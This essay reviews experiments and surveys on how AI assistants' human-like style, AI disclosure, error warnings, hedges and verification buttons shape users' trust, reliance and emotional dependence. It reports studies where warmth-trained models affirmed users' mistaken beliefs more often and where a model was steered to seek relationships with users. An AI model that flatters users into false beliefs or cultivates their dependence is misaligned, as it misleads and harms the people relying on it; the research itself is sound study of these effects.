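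A much larger experiment found that an assistant can seem more human without seeming more competent or gaining more trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday matters such as food. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

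People rated the first version as more human-like, by about 0.4 points out of 5, but no more competent or intelligent. They then played a game, with real rewards at stake, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The amounts were nearly identical, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small difference. People did send more messages to the human-like version. Khadpe and colleagues had found something similar with travel bots that they merely described as warm.

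The effect on trust varied somewhat between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with the human-like design but without the added warmth. These comparisons are exploratory because each version had only about 100 participants per country. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also chose topics on which the chatbot could get little wrong, and entrusting points to a chatbot differs from believing its explanation of a contract.

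In their first study, Yazan and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% mentioned its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned warmth. Either warmth has little influence or, as the researchers suspect, people do not notice its influence.

A chatbot's style can also change how competent it seems without changing trust much. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight personalities for a chatbot that talked to people about a charitable cause. Ratings of its competence differed across the personalities, but the differences in trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Participants trusted optimistic chatbots slightly more than pessimistic ones, by 0.22 points. If optimism has the same effect in an assistant that summarises contracts, a cheerful tone could offset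 the effect of a justified warning.

### When warmth changes the answer

Yazan and colleagues kept the facts the same in their warm and neutral answers, which isolates the effect of tone on the reader. But training a model to sound warm may also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models from 2024 on warmer versions of real conversations, then tested them on factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'.

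The gap grew to 11 points when the user's message included a mistaken belief. An owner who asks a warm model "I think the notice period is 30 days, is that right?" is therefore especially likely to get a false yes. The gap also grew, to about 12 points, when users expressed sadness.

Retraining alone does not explain the errors. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations to be cold and concise, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm without retraining it had a weaker and less consistent effect.

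These errors add to any effect that warmth has on users. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, and its users accept 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, they accept a wrong answer 12 times in 100. If a warmer voice raises both acceptance rates by ten points, that number rises to 14. If the voice has no effect on users but the model's error rate rises by 7.4 points, the number is about 16, and if both happen, it is about 19. In this example, the extra errors do more harm than the extra acceptance, but an experiment that used the same answers for both voices would detect only the extra acceptance.

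## Experiments on disclosure, stated limits and prompts to check

An assistant can also say that it is an AI, that it makes mistakes, or that it is unsure of a particular answer. People who learn that they are dealing with an AI tend to cooperate with it less, buy less from it and rate its advice lower, even when the advice is sound. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes usually changes little. Statements of doubt about a particular answer have led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People who use a button to check an answer are less inclined to believe it when it is false.

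### "I am an AI"

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. About half played at least 50 rounds with another person, and the rest played with a bot. The researchers told roughly half of the players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

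People cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with other people (41%), mainly because cooperation between humans declined while the bot kept its partners cooperating. But players who thought their partner was a bot cooperated less in every round. When the partner really was a bot, this belief lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

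The distrust was probably a mistake in this game, since players who cooperated more with the bots also earned more (r = 0.58). The distrust also reinforced itself, because the bot's algorithm tracks its expected payoff and attempts mutual cooperation less as that payoff falls. The expected payoff fell further with players who knew they were facing a bot.

In the best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by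 more than 79.7%. Those customers were curt with the chatbots and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to a prejudice against competent machines. They may be right, but a purchase doesn't show that a customer relied on the AI appropriately. Some customers may not have needed the product, in which case disclosure would have helped them avoid an unnecessary purchase. The effect was also smaller among customers who had used AI before, so it may well have shrunk since 2019.

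Medical advice is easier to judge, because a doctor can check whether it is correct. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which 2,280 people saw the same four exchanges between a patient and an online health service. The researchers attributed the replies to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. Only the third label was true, because a doctor had edited ChatGPT's replies and checked their accuracy.

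People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI had been involved, and a doctor's supervision did not improve the ratings. In the second study, they were also less willing to follow the advice. The gap in willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations, enough that a random person from the doctor group would be more willing than a random person from an AI group about 59 times in 100. Yet when participants could save a link to the service, 18.5% of the AI group and 19.3% of the doctor group saved it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

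Since the advice was accurate, any drop in people's willingness to follow it moved them towards underreliance. Other studies also suggest that the penalty has little to do with quality. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent and less trustworthy if the description mentioned any use of AI. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 points even when the doctor used AI only for administration. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a nurse more credible than advice from an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more.

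### Why less trust need not mean better judgement

A disclosure is the same for right and wrong answers. If it lowers acceptance of both equally, the accuracy formula implies that it makes users less accurate when the assistant is usually right.

Disclosure can still improve people's judgement in the long run, because it lets them learn what AI is like. Jiang (2025) ran three experiments in which 975 people chose partners from a mixed group of humans and bots. The bots were more generous, but people who didn't know which partners were bots attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and vice versa. Disclosure made people choose bots less often at first, but as they learned how each kind of partner behaved, they gradually came to choose bots more often than humans.

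The players in the prisoner's dilemma never overcame their distrust in 50 rounds. One difference is that each had a single partner and so nothing to compare it with. Someone who uses one assistant for everything similarly lacks a comparison, unless they sometimes check its work against another source.

People seem to react less to the possibility that an AI is involved than to a definite statement that it is. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports a study in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew an AI was making decisions for the other player, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

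Without disclosure, people in all these experiments might have thought they were dealing with a human or with a human's unaided work. Most users of an AI assistant already know it is an AI. The firm's owner learns nothing new about the contract summary from the statement "I am an AI", so the large effects on sales and cooperation probably don't carry over to AI assistants.

### What the law requires

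The law mainly addresses the first situation. If an AI system talks to people, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The article also requires AI-generated content to be identifiable.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must give clear notice that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also repeat the notice and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

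Neither rule requires an assistant to state how often it is wrong, so a company can comply with both and leave its users no better at spotting a false notice period. Even so, there are good reasons not to deceive people about whom they are talking to. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured the disadvantages of honesty and still concluded that only the people affected could decide to give it up.

### "Can make mistakes"

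Many chatbots display a small-print warning that they can make mistakes. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Half of them also saw a prominent version of the warning, which told them to check important information.

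Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The paper's title slightly overstates the certainty of this result, since the 95% confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of changing to more than two and a half times the odds. The students also followed so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have reduced their reliance further. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the AI appropriately. The warned students explained their disagreement with the AI somewhat more often (60% against 51%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

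A warning in the assistant's own answer did better in one experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information" and said that "I" might not know the whole context.

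On the logic questions, the people who saw this sentence followed wrong advice less often than the control group (44% against 56%) and right advice slightly more often (71% against 66%). Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice. This ratio was 1.62 for people who saw the sentence and 1.17 for the control group (p = 0.04). A good warning should have this effect, but it is surprising that a fixed sentence did, because it gave no clue about which advice was wrong. Perhaps it made people reread the question.

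This result may also have been due to chance. For each of three interventions, the researchers compared this ratio with the control group's once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, using a different definition of reliance each time. Only this one of the twelve overlapping comparisons reached significance. On the jars, the sentence made people move less towards the advice in general, but it did not make them detectably better at choosing when to do so. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

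Each participant saw the sentence only four times. Bo and colleagues expect users who see it many more times to start ignoring it, as they do with alarms that go off too often.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source before showing them AI-written misinformation. The warning lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not reduce the influence of the particular false claims.

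Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation that posts a disclaimer usually undercuts it by advertising the same system as reliable. A warning also doesn't necessarily protect the company. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

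### "I'm not sure, but"

An assistant can express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them could not answer unaided. Three groups saw answers with links to sources from "AI System A", a fictional search engine. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could use any other resource.

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. For one group, the researchers rewrote half of the openings to express doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, they used impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Users therefore read the doubt as the system's own, although the researchers had inserted it at random and hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

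| Outcome | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Said they used their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
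| Said they read the AI's linked sources | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | – |

(The figures in the last column for agreement and for right and wrong AI answers refer to answers that this group never saw.)

First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the assistant by six percentage points and raised their accuracy by nine, and both differences from the group without hedges were significant. Users' acceptance of wrong answers fell from 67% to 52%, while their acceptance of right answers did not fall. This seems to reflect better judgement, not just more caution, although Kim and colleagues call the comparison of right and wrong answers exploratory.

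Random hedges most likely improve judgement by prompting people to check answers. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Some said they opened the links because the system seemed unsure. People who check will usually keep a right answer and may drop a wrong one, so prompting them to check can help even if the hedges are unrelated to accuracy.

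But most of the gain in the first-person group seems to have come from a general wariness that spread to the unhedged answers as well. People in this group were correct on 75.7% of hedged answers and 73.6% of unhedged ones, both about ten points above the 63.9% of the group that never saw a hedge. If so, a few first-person doubts worked as a general warning, which small print fails to do. This group of 92 people may also have happened to be more careful from the start.

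The study provides only weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", although it is often taken to show this. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on overall agreement or accuracy, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on these measures either. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%. The clearest difference was in people's willingness to use the system again, which they rated 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

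First-person hedges may affect users differently from impersonal ones because they draw more attention to the system's own limitations. When asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited those limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. Microsoft, which employed most of the researchers, now includes first-person hedges in its design guidance. It also tells designers to test them on their own users, because measures against overreliance can backfire.

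Self-reports of checking should also be interpreted with care. Before statistical adjustment, between 64% and 72% of people in the AI groups said they had based an answer on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link only about a third of the time. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

On questions the AI answered incorrectly, users were less accurate than people who had no AI, whichever hedge the AI used. People without the AI based 93% of their answers on a web search, compared with 19% for people whose AI didn't hedge. The AI was wrong unusually often in this experiment, so skipping the search reduced accuracy more than it normally would.

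### Later work on doubt about an answer

The exact phrase an assistant uses to express confidence matters a great deal when people have nothing else to judge its answer by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's trivia answer instead of looking it up. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's", although the last three phrases are hard to tell apart. Every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people also saw reasons and sources, most still agreed with the hedged answers.

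An assistant can mark specific words as doubtful instead of expressing doubt in an opening phrase. In another group of Bo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's advice had red or pink highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. On the logic questions, people followed wrong advice less (38% against 56%), but they seemed to follow right advice less too (52% against 66%, not significant). They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A word's probability depends partly on how many other words would have fitted, so a highlight can mark an unusual phrasing instead of a doubtful claim.

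Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in information about where a system fails. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures improved error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. In a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model's wording matched its internal confidence. This requires a model that can identify its own likely errors. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable estimates of uncertainty are still harder to get from language models than from older prediction systems.

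Sources and visible contradictions were also associated with less reliance on wrong answers in a 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues think sources help because they make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer seem complete.

### "Chat, but verify"

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) gave people a way to check an AI assistant's answers, to test what users do once they have doubts. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked one question from a prepared set and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

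The experiment varied two things independently. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and the interface offered one of four kinds of verification:

- no verification option
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants had to click before they could continue
- a button that they could click if they wanted to check the answer

The warning and the buttons were part of the interface, so they correspond to what a maker says about its product. Participants then rated how credible they found the information.

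Participants found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines lack human intuition. In the abstract of an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, they instead emphasized a sense of social presence. The two explanations are compatible, but the change is a reason to be less confident in the psychological explanation than in the main effect.

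The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University article. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. People who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

Participants chose whether to click the optional button, so scepticism may have led them to check, rather than checking making them sceptical. Suppose half of the participants already doubt the ginger claim and would rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, while the other half would rate it at 5. If only the doubters click, and clicking changes nobody's mind, those who click will average 3, while a group without a button will average 4. Comparing the two averages would wrongly suggest that clicking lowered credibility by one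 point.

Two comparisons avoid this problem. The first compares everyone who had the optional button, whether or not they clicked it, with everyone who had no button. In the example, both groups average 4, which correctly shows no effect. The second uses the group with the required button, where everyone had to click, so nobody selected themselves. McVerry reports that trust fell among people who clicked, but doesn't separate those who chose to click from those who had to, and gives no effect sizes.

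The distinction matters when a designer decides whether to make the button optional. If clicking itself lowers the credibility of a false answer by one point and half of the users click, an optional button lowers the average by only half a point and misses the more trusting half. Requiring the click would reach those users too, but it would take up everyone's time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the same trade-off in its remarks on ethics, noting that constant checks burden users, while an interface that only signals that an answer has support may falsely reassure them.

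Every answer in the experiment was false, so a participant who distrusted everything would have done perfectly. A study of whether the button improves judgement would have to include correct answers and test whether people who click it still believe them. The button should do better than the icon in such a test, because the icon meant the same thing on every answer, while the button let people check whether there was evidence for a particular answer.

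### A blanket warning and a specific one

The accuracy formula shows how much this difference matters. As in the earlier example, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and users accept share *a* of its right answers and share *b* of its wrong ones. A blanket warning lowers both shares by ten percentage points. A specific warning appears on 60% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, on 10% of the right ones. Users may respond by accepting flagged answers 40 percentage points less often, or by looking up 40% of the flagged answers and finding the truth.

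| Warning and response | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Blanket warning, users reject more | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Specific warning, users reject more flagged answers | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Specific warning, users check some flagged answers | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The specific warning helps only modestly if users respond by rejecting the answers it flags. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting flagged answers raises accuracy only when more than half of them are wrong, and here 12 of every 20 are. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and flagged its answers at the same rates, about three-quarters of the flagged answers would be correct, and rejecting them more often would lower accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75. Checking them would still raise it slightly, to 0.79. As an assistant becomes more accurate, it becomes more important that its warnings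 lead users to check a source rather than just doubt the answer.

Checking takes time, which is another reason to prefer the specific warning. In the example, the specific warning leads to 8 checks per 100 answers. A blanket warning would lead to 40 if people checked the same share of the answers it covered. The extra checks would catch more errors, but the experiments with small print give little reason to think people would make them.

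"Compare the notice period with clause 9" has both advantages, since it names the doubtful figure and the place to check it. But the assistant will miss some errors, and an owner who gets used to such notes may take their absence as a sign that the rest of the summary is fine. Kim and colleagues' results on this are mixed. People who sometimes saw impersonal hedges agreed with the unhedged answers 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge and 79.5% among those who sometimes saw first-person hedges. The researchers did not test these differences. They also placed the hedges at random, so people had no reason to learn that an unhedged answer was safer, whereas they would learn this from an assistant whose warnings were usually right.

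## Surveys, interviews and long-term studies of users

Users need weeks to learn how reliable an assistant's answers and warnings are, but most of the experiments so far lasted a single session. Other researchers have followed people who use AI at work, in class or for company. In most of these studies, researchers ask users whether they see the AI as a tool or a colleague, rather than randomly assigning descriptions of it. Hardly any of the studies record whether people accepted wrong answers, so they are better evidence about trust than about overreliance.

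### The same users, surveyed four times

Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. They asked how far people saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor, and how credible they found it. The two answers were linked within individual surveys, and the link was mediated by how much people enjoyed using the AI and how intelligent it seemed. These results fit the idea that people's view of an AI affects how enjoyable and intelligent they find it, which in turn affects how far they believe it.

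The link between seeing an AI as a social actor and finding it credible has other possible explanations too. Suppose Ana sees the AI as a social actor and rates its credibility at 6 out of 7 in all four surveys, while Ben sees it as a tool and always rates it at 4. Each survey would show the link, but neither person has changed, so the data don't show what would happen to Ben's rating if he began to see the AI as a colleague. Ana may simply be more sociable or more optimistic about technology. Or she may have started to think of the AI as a colleague only after a year of good answers, in which case the credibility came first.

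Surveying the same people repeatedly allows a stricter test. Klein and Utz used a model that looks only at how each person's answers depart from their usual level. If seeing the AI as a social actor affects how credible people find it, then someone who sees it as more of a social actor than usual in one survey should later find it more enjoyable or intelligent than usual, and then rate its credibility differently than usual. Klein and Utz found no support for this sequence. The link within each survey may therefore reflect lasting differences between people. If so, a company that persuaded its users to see the AI as a social actor would have no reason to expect their trust to change.

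This doesn't rule out an effect, because few people may have changed their view of the AI, which would leave little change to study. The surveys were part of a project that questioned users six times within a year, so they could have missed an effect that lasted only days. The 133 people who dropped out may also have differed from those who stayed. Still, this was the easiest test for the causal interpretation to pass, and it failed. The survey behind the ALEX-3 experiment, which linked how leaders talk about AI to how managers feel, collected answers only once, so it can't be tested this way.

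A second analysis from the project, in Utz's *Communicative AI as Extended Mind*, also found no significant difference. Utz had expected people who saw AI as a social actor to think less of their own knowledge and reasoning than people who saw it as a tool. This would matter for reliance because people compare an aid's ability with their own.

### An AI teammate in a classroom

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent named Alex Ivy into 17 teams of undergraduates, 48 students in all. The teams met for about ten minutes of chat a week over five weeks, and the agent decided when to speak. In nine teams, it questioned ideas that the group had agreed on too quickly. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and praised overlooked contributions, but was not allowed to propose solutions. The researchers randomly assigned teams to the two versions, which differed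 by design in role and voice, although the word "teammate" applied to both.

Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the questioning agent in every session the researchers analysed, by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Yet in spoken reflections after the sessions, students with the supportive agent used words for teammates and peers more often than students with the questioning agent did. Some of them also called the supportive agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

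Nixon and colleagues are cautious about concluding that people can accept an AI as a teammate without finding it useful, because counting words does not reveal what a speaker thinks. A student who says "it was a terrible teammate" also uses the word "teammate". The supportive agent also spent its time drawing in quiet members, which may have given students more reason to talk about their peers. The low ratings are easier to explain, since the agent was not allowed to help with the task itself.

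The ratings also rose in sessions in which the agent contributed more text and fell when it contributed less. Students' trust in AI before the course predicted neither their ratings nor how those ratings changed. This agrees with the older research on automation, in which experience gradually replaces first impressions. Nixon and colleagues describe the students as calibrating their judgement to the agent. But the amount of text is a poor guide to its quality, so a user who judges an assistant by how much it writes could come to trust a verbose one without good reason. The study did not measure whether students accepted wrong suggestions.

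Students' views of their own teamwork followed a third pattern. Teams with the supportive agent began below the others and ended above them, a change that an employer trying out an AI "teammate" for one afternoon would have missed. The encouragement may have worked slowly, or the students may have bonded over their irritation with the agent. Teams that found the agent less helpful tended to improve more (r = 0.64), which fits the second explanation, but 17 teams are too few to decide between the two.

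### Who owns the mistake

The people who build AI products decide much of what an assistant conveys about itself. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies for about an hour each, and spoke to 15 of them again. The distinction between tools and teammates emerged when the researchers compared the answers; the interviewers had not mentioned either.

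Interviewees were mostly comfortable with a model that worked as a tool, making suggestions for a person to review. They saw errors as limitations of the tool or as misuse. They hesitated once a model began to take part in the reasoning. One user-experience researcher said that when a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams delayed or avoided using systems that worked well technically because they couldn't establish who would be accountable for the results. Others narrowed the task or added a review step until a person was clearly in charge again.

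Interviewees did welcome a model as a partner in brainstorming, where every idea is provisional and a person makes the final choice. In these accounts, the word "teammate" was a problem because it also stood for a real share in decisions, which renaming the model would not remove. If a product approves supplier contracts on its own, it is unclear who is responsible for a wrong notice period, even if its maker calls it a tool.

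The designers' worry about unclear responsibility matches the ALEX-3 results at firms with AI on their organisation charts, where managers took less responsibility for an AI employee's drafts. But the designers were making predictions and justifying their choices, and nobody counted errors. They also work for companies that must defend their products if something goes wrong, so they have reasons to care about accountability that ordinary users lack. The interviews show that fear of unclear responsibility affects what companies build, but not whether people check an AI's work less when it is described as a collaborator.

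### Calling it a tool and treating it otherwise

How people describe an AI may not match how they interact with it. For *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) ran three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers, who interpret interviews and similar material. Each participant used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise fictional interviews and propose research questions. The team then compared the chat logs with what participants had said about AI in a survey and a group discussion.

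Gulay and colleagues use the term "relational dissonance" for the gap between how people describe an AI and how they interact with it. One participant likened AI to a powerful calculator but began by telling it that it was an experienced researcher. Another compared it to a car they were learning to drive, then praised it with "Excellent work!" The researchers sorted participants by their main way of interacting. Seven were "directors", who gave orders, and seven were "trainers", who corrected and coached the AI. The rest treated it as a partner, took guidance from it or passively accepted what it produced. Most people changed roles, and some moved from giving orders to collaborating to deferring within minutes.

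Some of this behaviour has a more ordinary explanation, since telling a model that it is an expert is a common technique for getting better answers, and people thank all sorts of things out of habit. The workshops' poster advertised the theme of human-AI relations, which may have attracted people already interested in it. Gulay and colleagues do not regard the gap as an error to correct.

People who are sociable with an assistant can still check its work. The participant who wrote "Excellent work!" also asked the model to indicate when it did not know something. Another exchanged compliments with ChatGPT after correcting it twice. The owner of the firm could thank an assistant for a contract summary and then check the summary against the contract.

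The finding causes more trouble for questionnaires, because a researcher who answers "tool" may be reporting what a careful professional ought to think. If so, surveys that sort people by whether they see an assistant as a tool or a social actor, including Klein and Utz's, partly measure how people like to describe themselves.

### What reliance means with a companion

Replika and Character.AI are companion products, which offer conversation with a friend, partner or fictional character. Their users may accept false statements of fact, as anyone might, but they may also follow a companion's advice about their lives or become emotionally dependent on it, meaning that they feel they need the chatbot and are distressed without it. Appropriate reliance is harder to define here because a question such as whether to leave a partner can't be settled by checking a document.

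*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) distinguishes reliance on an output from "problematic use", in which people find it hard to control how they use AI and it interferes with the rest of their lives. Either can occur without the other. Someone could doubt every fact an AI companion states and still be unable to stop using it, or could follow bad medical advice from an assistant they have used only once.

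Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that British users also seek personal guidance from general language models, not just companion products, and trust their advice on a range of topics. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had some participants discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these, 75% later reported following its advice, but it did not improve their well-being. That is a high rate after one conversation with a general-purpose model, though whether it was too high depends on how good the advice was.

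### A month of daily conversations

The first large trial of longer use came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The instructions for the two voices changed what the assistant said as well as how it sounded, so the researchers wrote the assistant's self-description.

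Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those using the engaging voice, the most human-like version, were the least emotionally dependent on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. People using either voice were also very slightly less lonely than those using text. These differences are small, and dependence was low to begin with, at 1.45.

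The result is hard to interpret, however, because it is adjusted for time spent. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the voice probably caused some of the extra use. If extra use causes dependence, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the voice's effect. Fang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.10 for the link between daily use and dependence. If that means 0.10 points per minute, and the link is causal, the 1.8 extra minutes would add about 0.18 points, more than the 0.11 by which the engaging voice appeared to reduce dependence.

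People in the trial who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels, but nobody knows whether heavier use was the cause. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and a bad month could make someone both lonely and talkative. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent at the end, as were people who saw it more as a friend. The cause is unclear here too, since trust and friendship could lead to dependence, or dependent people could give warmer ratings.

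The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people, but the season could explain both.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports whether participants said they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI at the start and end of the trial. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The changes were negligible among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, the results are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations with time.

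This shift in preference seems inconsistent with the dependence scores, though. With use held constant, people assigned to personal topics were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own. Perhaps they had learned that an AI is a tolerable listener without coming to need one. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the stated preference may not match whom people actually turn to. If the shift is real, it happened even though the assistant had no companion label and no instruction to act as an emotional supporter.

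### A model steered towards friendship

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that varied only the assistant's manner, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, to adjust how "relationship-seeking" the model was. This trait combined humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. The model behaved like an eager friend when the trait was strengthened and was cold and formal when it was weakened.

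The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. The table gives the effect of each choice in points out of 100.

| Users' answers | Relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one | Emotional topics instead of political ones |
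|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

The friendlier model changed people's view of what they were talking to about five times as much as it changed their reliance. This matches the short experiments, where descriptions changed beliefs more than behaviour, and the pattern held through a month of daily contact. The topic affected reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did. People relied more on the AI for emotional matters, even though they found it less helpful there.

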